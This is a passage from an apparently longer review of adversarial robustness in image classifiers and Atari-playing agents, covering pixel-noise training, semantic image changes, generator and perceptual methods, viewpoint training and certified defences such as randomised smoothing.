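MNIST also makes it unusually easy to see what a network learns from pixel noise. Most pixels in these images are exactly zero, or black. Tramèr and Boneh inspected a network trained on L-infinity noise and found that its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below ε. This threshold blocks noise in the background, because the attacker cannot raise a black pixel above ε. It does not help with a rotated digit, whose strokes are still bright but in different places, and the network's accuracy under rotations and shifts was about 0.2%.

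The threshold also made some test results misleading. Below it, small changes to the input do not affect the network's output, so the gradient gives an attack no direction to search in. The network looked robust to L1 and L2 noise until Tramèr and Boneh broke it with attacks that use no gradients. Robustness that appears to transfer from one kind of perturbation to another can therefore be an artefact of a weak attack.

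### How SA-DDQN and RADIAL train an agent

The best-known evidence that training against pixel noise can harm agents concerns two methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. In both, a network estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect from taking action a on screen s, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Both methods add a penalty to the ordinary training loss to keep this action the same throughout the epsilon-ball B(s), the set of all screens within ε of s.

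SA-DDQN comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose work on false observations introduced the three-state example described earlier. If a* is the action that the network prefers on the unaltered screen, the penalty is

$$R(\theta)=\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^{*}}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^{*})\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

The expression in square brackets is how far another action's estimate exceeds that of a* on the altered screen. Suppose the agent normally prefers "up", estimated at 5.0, to "down", estimated at 4.0, but somewhere in the ball the estimates become 4.4 and 4.7. The penalty is then 0.3, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Once "up" leads by at least c everywhere in the ball, the penalty stays at −c and has no further effect.

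RADIAL (Oikarinen et al., 2021) replaces each pixel with an interval instead of searching the ball for a worst screen. With a bound of one level, a pixel of 120 becomes the range from 119 to 121. RADIAL then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values the network could produce, ending with a range for the value of each action. It penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions, with more weight where the actions differ more in value, because confusing them would lose the agent more reward.

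Neither penalty constrains the network outside the ball, and both have a weakness inside it. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, point out that these methods keep the agent's immediate action steady but ignore where that action leads. In their example, two agents walk home equally well, but one takes a route right beside a bomb, where a tiny deviation is fatal. Their own method, WocaR-RL, estimates the long-term return if an attacker could push the agent into its worst reachable action at every later step, and trains the agent to keep that return high. The attacker is still limited to an epsilon-ball, so the method improves protection against pixel noise but is not claimed to protect against changes in brightness or rotation.

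### Fine detail and gradual change

The frequency explanation relies on describing pictures as sums of waves. A chessboard pattern that alternates at every pixel has a high spatial frequency, a gradual fade from dark to light across the image has a low one, and a uniform change in brightness has a frequency of zero. Adversarial noise usually contains a lot of fine detail, so a network trained to resist it might stop relying on such detail and depend more on gradual variation. A change in lighting would then disturb it more.

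Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, tested this on agents that play the Atari games RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. For both SA-DDQN agents and ordinary ones, she computed the smallest perturbation that would change the agent's action while altering no pixel by more than 1/255. She then used a Fourier transform to measure how much energy each perturbation had at each frequency. The perturbations that worked on SA-DDQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that worked on ordinary agents. They also show that SA-DDQN does not keep the action fixed on every screen, even within the bound for which it was certified.

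In a second test, Korkmaz set each pixel of the screen to zero in turn and measured how much value the agent would lose by acting on the altered screen. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was sensitive to several rows of pixels in a part of the screen that its character cannot visit, while the SA-DDQN agent was sensitive to a column elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two agents had similar patterns. The SA-DDQN agents' sensitivity was also concentrated in fewer pixels. On a scale from 1 (a single pixel accounts for all the sensitivity) to 84 (all pixels matter equally), the Pong agents scored 1.95 with SA-DDQN and 49.8 with ordinary training.

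These results suggest that training against pixel noise replaces some of an agent's weaknesses with new ones and leaves others unchanged. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, likewise reports that adversarially trained and ordinary agents share directions of high sensitivity, so a perturbation computed for one can also harm the other.

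But the perturbations in the frequency test are still pixel noise within a tiny bound. Their greater low-frequency energy is a reason to expect trouble with lighting, but it doesn't demonstrate that trouble.

### Semantic changes in Atari games

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) aimed to demonstrate this. It altered the screens that Atari agents see in six ways: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, a sideways or vertical shift, a change of perspective, and JPEG compression artefacts. The same alteration applies to every frame, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the agent. The brightness and contrast change replaces each pixel value s with αs + β.

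Games score on different scales, so she measured the damage as a normalised impact:

$$I=\frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Score}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Score}_{\min}}$$

Here Score_min is the lowest possible score in the game. An impact of 0 means the agent's score did not drop, and an impact of 1 means it fell to Score_min. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, if an agent normally scores 21 but scores 0 on altered screens, the impact is 0.5.

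She also measured how different the altered screens look, using a perceptual distance called LPIPS. It feeds both pictures to an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations, which track human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. If y_l(s) stands for the normalised activations in layer l, w_l for fixed weights, and H_l and W_l for the layer's height and width, the distance is

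$$P(s,\hat s)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(y_l(s)_{hw}-y_l(\hat s)_{hw}\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

On ordinary agents in five games, the semantic changes did about as much damage as optimised pixel noise, usually at a smaller perceptual distance. In Pong, a perspective change that moved the corners of the screen by at most three pixels had an impact of 0.996 at a distance of 0.014, while optimised noise had an impact of 0.995 at a distance of 0.613. One exception was blur in BankHeist, which was further from the original than the noise was, at 0.167 against 0.066.

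Korkmaz calls the semantic changes visually imperceptible, but some of them are probably visible. For example, the brightness and contrast setting for BankHeist (α = 1.2, β = 40) raises a pixel value of 100 to 160, which most people comparing the two screens would presumably notice.

The comparison between training methods has two parts, which support different conclusions. One part applies the settings already used on the ordinary agents to agents trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL. The table gives the impact in each case.

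| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
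| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nearly every agent collapsed, however it was trained. This is good evidence that training against pixel noise does not protect against these changes, but most of the scores are too close together to show which training is worse. The largest difference favours adversarial training. In BankHeist, the SA-DDQN agent lost almost nothing to blur, with an impact of 0.003 against 0.983 for the ordinary agent. Both adversarially trained agents also lost less to blur in Pong. The perturbation settings may slightly favour the adversarially trained agents, because Korkmaz reused settings already known to harm ordinary agents and did not retune them.

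The claim that ordinary training is more robust rests on the other part of the comparison, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of each change. When she added between 3.1 and 20 levels of brightness, the adversarially trained agent's impact was close to 1, while the ordinary agent was hardly affected. She reports that the adversarially trained agent also did worse over a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, her earlier workshop version, compared only SA-DDQN with ordinary training and reached the same conclusion for the same four changes.

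The two parts are compatible because a strong enough change defeats every agent, while the difference appears at milder settings, which an agent is also more likely to encounter by accident. A shift of 3.1 levels is barely noticeable and lies only just outside the one-level bound within which SA-DDQN is supposed to keep its action the same.

Distance alone cannot explain this result, because the ordinary agent had no protected ball and still did better than the others. Something about adversarial training itself must have made the network more fragile, which is consistent with both the trade-off and the frequency explanations.

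Korkmaz favours an explanation based on frequency. The brightness result fits, since a uniform change in brightness has the lowest possible frequency. The SA-DDQN agent's resistance to blur also fits, because blur removes fine detail, which an agent trained against fine noise should have learned to do without. Kang and colleagues' results for image classifiers offer some further support, since L2 training helped least against fog, which varies fairly gradually across a picture.

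Other results fit the frequency explanation less well. Compression artefacts also remove fine detail, yet the SA-DDQN agents collapsed under them, and in the tests of varying strength the adversarially trained agents did worse than ordinary ones. They also did worse under rotation, which Korkmaz too classes as mainly a high-frequency change. RADIAL trains against the same kind of noise as SA-DDQN but gave no protection from blur in BankHeist. Frequency may partly explain the brightness results, but it does not predict which changes an agent will withstand.

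Atari is also a narrow test, because the games have flat colours and a fixed viewpoint. Neither kind of agent saw a brighter screen during training, so the ordinary agent's tolerance of 20 extra levels of brightness was a by-product. At the stronger fixed settings, which added 40 levels and changed the contrast, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed almost completely too.

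## Does training on semantic image changes protect image models?

An obvious remedy for failures like those in the Atari tests is to include semantic changes in adversarial training. With image classifiers, this works well for the changes included but much less well for others, so most research has tried to widen the set of changes. It is less clear how much searching for the worst change helps, which matters because picking brightness levels and angles at random takes far less computation.

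### Generalised adversarial training

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers against six changes at once, a method they call generalised adversarial training. Five of the changes are semantic, each set by a single number, δ. The attacker can shift the hue by any amount, rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees, change brightness by up to 0.2 on a 0–1 scale (51 levels out of 255), and multiply saturation or contrast by anything from 0.7 to 1.3. The sixth change is L-infinity noise, limited to 8 levels on small images and 4 on ImageNet.

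All five semantic changes are differentiable formulas, so the attacker can search for a bad δ by gradient, just as with pixel noise:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\text{clip}_{[\alpha,\beta]}\Big(\delta^{t}+\eta\cdot\text{sign}\big(\tfrac{\partial L}{\partial \delta^{t}}\big)\Big)$$

Here α and β are the ends of the permitted range and η is the step size. For rotation, the test attack takes ten steps of 2.5 degrees. If it starts at −3 degrees and the loss rises with the angle, it moves to −0.5 degrees, then 2 degrees, and never goes past 10 degrees. A grid search over ten levels of each of five changes would need 100,000 versions of every picture. Hsiung and colleagues found that the gradient search fooled classifiers more often than a grid search did, with much less computation.

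The attacker applies the changes one after another, and their order can affect whether the classifier is fooled. Six changes can come in 720 orders. In one example, a classifier trained on L-infinity noise recognised a photograph of a warplane under one order but got it wrong when the noise came after the changes in hue, saturation and rotation.

The order of the changes matters even when their settings stay the same. Suppose a patch of sky in the photograph has the value 0.5. Adding 0.2 in brightness and then multiplying by a contrast factor of 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. The two results differ by about 15 levels, nearly twice the noise bound of 8. The position of the noise probably also matters because noise computed last fits the picture that the classifier will see, whereas a later rotation moves and partly smooths noise computed earlier. On ImageNet, a hue shift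 followed by noise fooled the pixel-trained classifier on 72.3% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, compared with 64.6% when the noise came first.

Hsiung and colleagues search for a bad order using a table of weights, with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each change. If the first row gives hue 0.6 and rotation 0.4, the first step blends a hue-shifted copy of the picture and a rotated copy in those proportions. The blend varies smoothly with the weights, so the gradient shows which weights to raise. After each update, the method rescales the table so that every row and column sums to one, then derives a definite order from it.

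The table below gives accuracy in percent. "Pixel noise" is AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, run under the L-infinity bound. SVHN is a dataset of house number photos.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Five semantic changes | All six changes | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel noise only | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 | 49.2 |
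| CIFAR-10, generalised | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, pixel noise only | 62.4 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet, generalised | 60.0 | 38.9 | 11.8 | 20.9 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.4 | 68.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, pixel noise only | 90.3 | 34.7 | 10.6 | 44.2 |
| SVHN, generalised | 93.6 | 83.7 | 28.2 | 38.2 |

Compared with pixel-only training, generalised training more than doubled accuracy under the five semantic changes but lowered pixel robustness by six to eight points. Protection against all six changes together was weak, and even the best ImageNet classifier labelled about one picture in eight correctly.

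The classifiers in the pixel-only rows did worse under semantic changes than ordinary ones did on all three datasets, which is better evidence that pixel training can do harm than most of the Atari results. On CIFAR-10, the worst brightness setting made the pixel-trained classifier misclassify 11.7% of the pictures it had originally got right, against 3.3% for the ordinary classifier. For contrast changes the figures were 8.4% and 1.6%, but for rotation they were close, at 9.3% and 8.0%. Korkmaz's explanation, that pixel training makes networks more sensitive to gradual variation, fits these results. It fits ImageNet less well, because the pixel-trained classifier was clearly worse under rotation there too (19.9% against 12.2%).

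These tests use the same changes and ranges as the training, and almost the same search. They don't cover fog or a rotation of 20 degrees. The hue range, which spans the whole colour wheel, may also be too wide for some classes, since changing the hue could change the correct label for a fruit or bird that people recognise partly by its colour.

Hsiung and colleagues also argue that ranking models by pixel tests is misleading. They took the top ten models on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by resistance to attack, and compared their ranking under AutoAttack with their rankings under two versions of the researchers' own attack. The correlation was weak, at 0.36 when their attack applied its image changes in random order and 0.38 when it searched for an order. But the rankings from these two versions correlated even less with each other, at 0.16. Much of the disagreement may be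 noise, since the comparison covers only ten closely matched models.

### Using a generator to define the changes

Unlike a change in brightness, adding snow or make-up to an image has no simple formula. An attacker can instead use a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers z (a latent code) into a picture, and search over the code rather than the pixels.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, did this with StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces. The coarse part of StyleGAN's code controls features such as pose, and the fine part mainly controls the colour scheme. For a smile detector, Gowal and colleagues assume that the fine part has no bearing on the correct answer. They first find the code that reproduces a training photograph, then keep its coarse part, z∥, and search for the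 worst fine part, z⊥:

$$\max_{z_\perp}\; L\big(f(\text{dec}(z_\parallel,z_\perp)),\,y\big)$$

Here dec is the generator and f is the classifier. The search starts from the fine part of a randomly generated face and adjusts it slightly using gradients. It tries up to five such starting points.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, this raised the smile detector's accuracy from 90.22% to 92.29%, which removes about a fifth of its errors. Training on pixel changes of up to 8 levels lowered accuracy to 89.29%. These accuracies are for ordinary test photographs, so they measure how well the detector generalises and are only weak evidence of its resistance to an attacker. The set of allowed changes excludes changes of pose and anything that StyleGAN cannot draw. The method also assumes that the fine part does not affect the label, which would be wrong for a classifier of hair colour.

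Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the set of changes from pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered. Their generator g takes a picture x and a code z and returns an altered version of x. The permitted set is

$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x)\;:\;\lVert z\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

This is again a norm bound, but it limits the code z instead of the pixels, so a small change in z can brighten or blur the whole picture. The attacker searches by applying the usual gradient steps to z.

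Wong and Kolter trained the generator on CIFAR-10 pictures paired with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog and blur. At the largest radius tested, ε = 10.2, a classifier trained on the worst corruptions found by search kept 55.6% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for one trained on L2 pixel noise and 10.1% for one trained normally. A quarter of the real corruptions' codes lie outside that radius, and corruptions unlike those in the training pairs may too. The first classifier reached 89.9% accuracy on three kinds of corruption left out of training, compared with 68.1% for the normally trained one, but nobody had searched for the worst versions of these corruptions.

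Paired pictures are hard to collect because someone has to capture the same scene under both conditions. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, need only unlabelled pictures from each condition, such as a batch of clear traffic signs and a batch of snowy ones. From these they learn a model G(x, δ) that adds a variable amount of snow to any picture, and in the inner search they look for a δ that raises the classifier's loss. At best, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures was 30 percentage points higher than with other methods. Robey and colleagues could also combine several such models, or reuse one on a new dataset. The training does not cover conditions for which nobody has collected pictures.

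Recent attacks often use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from it in many small steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes several ways of steering those steps towards pictures that a classifier misclassifies. One attack it covers, by Chen and colleagues, alters the picture at each step and succeeds almost every time against leading RobustBench models. Those models rely on adversarial training against pixel noise, so their high ranking is little evidence that they can withstand changes made by a diffusion model.

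Diffusion models have so far done more to protect classifiers against pixel perturbations than against semantic changes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal for the classifier. This improves adversarial training, but the main test is AutoAttack, which doesn't measure robustness to lighting or weather. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on top of a frozen diffusion model, which takes less compute than full adversarial training and still gives some robustness. However, the resulting classifier is less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both unaltered and attacked images.

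### Using a perceptual distance to define the changes

A list or a generator covers particular changes, and training on one change may give no protection against another. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), an ImageNet-100 classifier trained against adversarial recolouring had 69.3% accuracy on adversarially recoloured images, but at most 0.2% under each of four other attacks (L-infinity noise, L2 noise, JPEG distortion and slight warping).

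Their own approach allows every change that a person would not notice. They approximate this set with LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Korkmaz also used. In a study where participants saw two pictures one after the other and judged whether they were the same, the distance correlated closely (r = 0.94) with how often people noticed a difference. The attacker looks for an altered picture x̃ that solves

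$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where d is the perceptual distance. Changes within the limit ε cost the attacker nothing, and beyond it the penalty grows with the distance. During training, a faster version of the search saves time by allowing x̃ to end up slightly over the limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues then measured the share of ImageNet-100 pictures that a classifier got right under all five attacks. Perceptual training, which used none of the five, reached 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. This is probably because the five attacks change a picture by similar perceptual distances but very different pixel distances, so a single moderate limit on perceptual distance can cover them all.

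Perceptual training does not cover clearly visible changes, such as a sticker that leaves the object recognisable, and large shifts in hue and brightness seem to be excluded too. When Hsiung and colleagues tested a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 classifier on their five semantic changes, its accuracy was 17.5%, lower than with ordinary training (44.2%) or pixel training (21.3%). Protection is also incomplete against the changes that perceptual training does cover. The strongest perceptual attack reduced the best ImageNet-100 classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

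### Training over camera viewpoints

A single image does not contain enough information to show an object from behind. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, therefore build a neural radiance field (NeRF) for each training object. A NeRF is a network that learns from many photographs how an object's colour and density vary in space, and can then render the object from new angles. Six numbers, together called v, give the camera's rotation (three numbers) and position (three numbers), each within a fixed range.

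The inner search looks for a whole distribution p of bad viewpoints:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

R(v) is the rendered picture, and H(p) is the entropy of the distribution p, which is larger when p is more spread out. Viewpoints that fool the classifier usually form several clusters, such as views from above and views from behind. An earlier attack, ViewFool, used a single Gaussian, which could cover only one cluster, and classifiers trained on it overfitted to that attack. Ruan and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians instead. Computing gradients through the renderer takes too much memory, so they estimate the search direction from the classifier's loss at sampled viewpoints. They then fine-tune the classifier on a mix of ordinary pictures and pictures rendered from the viewpoints that fool it.

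The training used 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 classes. Ruan and colleagues report large gains in viewpoint robustness for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, including on objects absent from training. Earlier work with a conventional renderer and a small set of 3D models had mainly improved robustness on the training objects. Ruan and colleagues also published a test set, ImageNet-V+, with nearly 100,000 pictures from viewpoints that the search had found. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) extends viewpoint training to vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text.

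This set of viewpoints doesn't cover changes in lighting or background, and some of the views it includes may be unfair tests. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a study of nine large pretrained vision models, distinguishes unusual views from accidental ones. In an accidental view, the angle hides the object's structure, as when a painting is seen from the side. More training can help with unusual views, but it can't recover structure that the image doesn't show. A search for the highest loss will tend to find accidental views unless the permitted range excludes them.

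### Searched changes against random ones

Three of these papers compare searching for the worst image change with sampling changes at random from the same or a similar set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Trained on random changes | Trained on searched changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, ordinary corruptions | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| Wong and Kolter, worst-case corruptions | 43.4 | 55.6 |
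| Wong and Kolter, ordinary lighting | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Wong and Kolter, worst-case lighting | 24.7 | 35.4 |
| Hsiung and colleagues, five worst-case semantic changes | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| Gowal and colleagues, smile detection | 90.36 | 92.29 |
| Gowal and colleagues, coloured digits, balanced generator | 88.55 | 85.07 |
| Gowal and colleagues, coloured digits, 99.9% red generator | 53.56 | 85.00 |

Searching for worst-case changes during training helped by 11 to 20 points when the test also searched for the worst case, but made almost no difference on ordinary corruptions and lighting. In the lighting experiment, models labeled the materials in a photograph. The simplest method, training directly on real photographs of scenes under different lights, scored 45.2% under ordinary conditions, ahead of both methods that used the learned generator. Under worst-case lighting it scored 27.1%, compared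 with 35.4% for training on searched changes.

Gowal and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits shows when searching also helps on ordinary data. In their training pictures, a digit's colour was a misleading clue to its identity, so a generator supplied the same digits in other colours. When the generator produced red, green and blue equally often, random mixing did slightly better than searching, perhaps because adversarial training is less stable. When 99.9% of the generator's own training digits were red, random mixing would produce a green or blue digit only about once in a thousand draws, but the search still found those colours because the classifier kept getting them wrong.

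None of these comparisons gives the two methods equal computation, so they don't show which works better for the same amount of it. The difference in computation can be large. During training, Hsiung and colleagues' attack takes seven gradient steps for each of six changes, or 42 steps per picture, for each update to the classifier's weights, while drawing random settings takes no gradient steps.

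The random version in their comparison may also have been weaker than necessary, because they generated the randomly altered pictures in advance, whereas ordinary augmentation draws new settings each time a picture comes up. Even so, random changes account for much of the benefit. A comparable classifier trained only on pixel noise scored 8.1% on the same test, so the rise to 47.5% with random changes covers about two-thirds of the distance to 67.8%. Random augmentation seems like the sensible starting point, and a search seems worth adding if the harmful settings are rare or if someone is likely to look for them.

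### Accuracy and training time

Generalised training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 13 points on CIFAR-10, from 95.2% to 82.1%, and by 16 points on ImageNet. Pixel noise seems responsible for most of this, since training on pixel noise alone lowered accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on ImageNet. Methods that leave out pixel noise can reduce accuracy much less. Wong and Kolter's classifier lost only 0.6 points on unaltered pictures, and Gowal and colleagues' smile detector improved.

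Adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered pictures even without pixel noise. In Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet-100 tests, accuracy on these pictures was 89.1% after ordinary training and 90.1% after training on recolouring, but 77.1% after training on slight warping. It was 72.6% after perceptual training, which has to cover many subtle distortions at once.

On eight V100 graphics processors, generalised training of a CIFAR-10 classifier took about 16 hours with the image changes in random order and 28 hours with a searched order. Searching raised accuracy under all six changes from 18.8% to 21.8%, but accuracy under the five semantic changes rose only from 66.0% to 66.6%. For ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues used random orders to save time, but training still took about three days on 64 processors, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours. They started from networks already trained against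 pixel noise because training from scratch was unstable.

Perceptual training takes only slightly longer than pixel training, according to Laidlaw and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 it took a quarter as long as a method that runs every attack on each picture and trains on the worst, and it held up better against the combined attacks (27.8% versus 21.4%). Viewpoint training also requires building a NeRF for every object, and Ruan and colleagues needed a much faster variant of NeRF to make the training practical.

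## Which defences do not depend on adversarial training?

Adversarial training protects a model against the attacks that its search can find, but a better search may still find an input that fools the model. Certification aims to prove that no change within a stated range will alter the model's answer. The strongest proofs are for image classifiers and cover changes that one or two numbers can describe. Other defences work at run time, by correcting or checking the input before the model acts on it.

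### Voting over random brightness levels

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. The original version adds random noise to the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead varies the parameter of a transformation. To protect against changes in brightness, for example, it shifts each copy's brightness by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

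Suppose the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B. The vote cannot change as long as the attacker shifts the brightness by less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.2 on a 0–1 brightness scale, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.1 × 2.56, or about 0.26. That is about 65 levels out of 255, or about eight times the usual pixel-noise bound of 8.

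The proof works because brightness shifts add up. If the attacker adds α and the system adds a random b, the picture's brightness shifts by α + b, so the attack only moves the centre of the random shifts from 0 to α. The worst-case classifier is correct for every shift below some cut-off and wrong for every shift above it. To be correct on 90% of copies, it needs a cut-off of 1.28σ, or 0.256. An attack of that size pushes half the copies past the cut-off and ties the vote, while any smaller attack leaves the correct class ahead.

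Sideways shifts also add up if the system fills the gap at the edge with a reflection of the picture. Gaussian blurs add up if the parameter is the square of the blur radius. Changing contrast and brightness together needs a modified formula because contrast multiplies pixel values.

Within the radius, the guarantee holds for any value the attacker picks, even with full knowledge of the defence. Li and colleagues cannot know p_A exactly, so they estimate it from 100,000 copies of each picture and accept a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is wrong. They also leave out clipping, which occurs because no value in an image file can exceed 255. A strongly brightened patch therefore turns plain white, and darkening it afterwards does not bring the detail back.

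A deployed system receives only the altered picture, so if the attacker's shift was larger than R, a wrong label may win the vote by a wide margin and get its own certificate. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

### Why rotation and scaling are harder

Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees. After a rotation, pixels fall between the points of the original grid, so the software averages neighbouring values, and a second rotation averages them again. An attacker's rotation followed by a random one therefore differs from a single rotation by the sum of the angles, and the argument used for brightness fails. Scaling has the same problem.

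Li and colleagues deal with this by covering the range in small steps. They rotate the picture to a series of angles α₁, α₂ and so on, and apply ordinary pixel-noise smoothing at each one. This gives an L2 radius around each rotated picture within which the vote cannot change. They then bound the interpolation error, which is the greatest distance between any rotated picture in the range and the nearest sampled one:

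$$M=\max_{\alpha}\,\min_{i}\,\lVert \phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\rVert_2$$

where φ(x, α) is the picture x rotated by α. If M is smaller than the smallest of the radii, the protected regions overlap along the whole path and the certificate covers every angle in the range. To bound M without checking infinitely many angles, Li and colleagues calculate how fast the picture can change as it turns and add a margin for the gaps.

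Here a small pixel bound does help against a large semantic change, because the region around each sampled angle only has to reach the next one. However, the method needs many angles (556 in a timing example for CIFAR-10) and a classifier that tolerates a good deal of pixel noise.

The table gives Li and colleagues' ImageNet results as percentages of 500 test pictures. "Certified" is the share that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a proof. The last two columns give accuracy under adaptive attacks.

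| Change | Range | Smoothed, unaltered | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 72.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 72.6 | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation | ±30° | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling | ±30% | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 74.4%, so protection against brightness changes lowered accuracy very little. Protection against rotation and scaling lowered it so much that the defence had little or no practical benefit. Under attack, the smoothed classifier was about as accurate as the ordinary one for rotation and 13 points less accurate for scaling. Results were better on the smaller pictures of CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of pictures for rotations up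 to 30 degrees. Accuracy under attack there was 69.4%, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary network.

Combining changes also lowers the figures. Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet pictures against blur, shift, brightness and contrast changes applied together, within narrower ranges. The ordinary network had 4.0% accuracy under the same combination.

The networks behind these results were trained on randomly altered images, with no search for the worst alteration, although some of the ImageNet networks started from models already certified against L2 noise. Some of the benefit extended to changes the certificate does not cover. On the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the smoothed classifier reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for AugMix and 53.9% for ordinary training. On the ImageNet version, its accuracy fell between those of AugMix and ordinary training. Both benchmarks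 use fixed corruptions, so they do not test attacks optimised against the classifier.

### Intervals and linear bounds

Unlike smoothing, which builds a new classifier out of votes, a second family of methods examines an existing network and gives a proof with no statistical risk. The simplest is interval propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation that RADIAL uses inside a pixel bound. Here each pixel's interval covers the values it can take as the picture rotates within a range, such as −10 to 10 degrees. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no rotation in the range can change the answer.

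Intervals bound each pixel separately, even though pixels change together. Suppose two pixels both have the value t, which rises from 0 to 1 as the picture turns. Their difference is always zero, but two intervals from 0 to 1 allow any difference between −1 and 1. Convex relaxation avoids much of this error. In its linear form, it encloses each pixel between two lines that can slope with t, which preserves the connection between the pixels. Intervals are the special case in which the lines are flat.

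Splitting the range into small pieces and checking each separately reduces the error in both methods. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) relies on this, because intervals take so little computation that a verifier can check very many pieces.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues found in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) that splitting the range of rotations into small pieces does not always make up for loose bounds. Their tool, Super-DeepG, samples a few angles, fits a line just below each pixel's values, and lowers it enough to stay below any value the pixel could take between samples. It builds an upper line the same way. On a CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy, it certified 65% of pictures for rotations up to 10 degrees, using 1-degree pieces and 1.9 seconds per picture. FGV, an interval-based verifier, certified only 23% with a million pieces, and using ten million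 did not help.

On a different network, trained to suit FGV, both tools certified about 63%, so how much a verifier can prove evidently depends on how the network was trained as well as on the bounds. An older tool, DeepG, matched Super-DeepG's 65% but took 2,390 seconds per picture. However, DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, while Super-DeepG ran on a graphics card. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of pictures for rotations up to 5 degrees.

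### Moving cameras and changes without a formula

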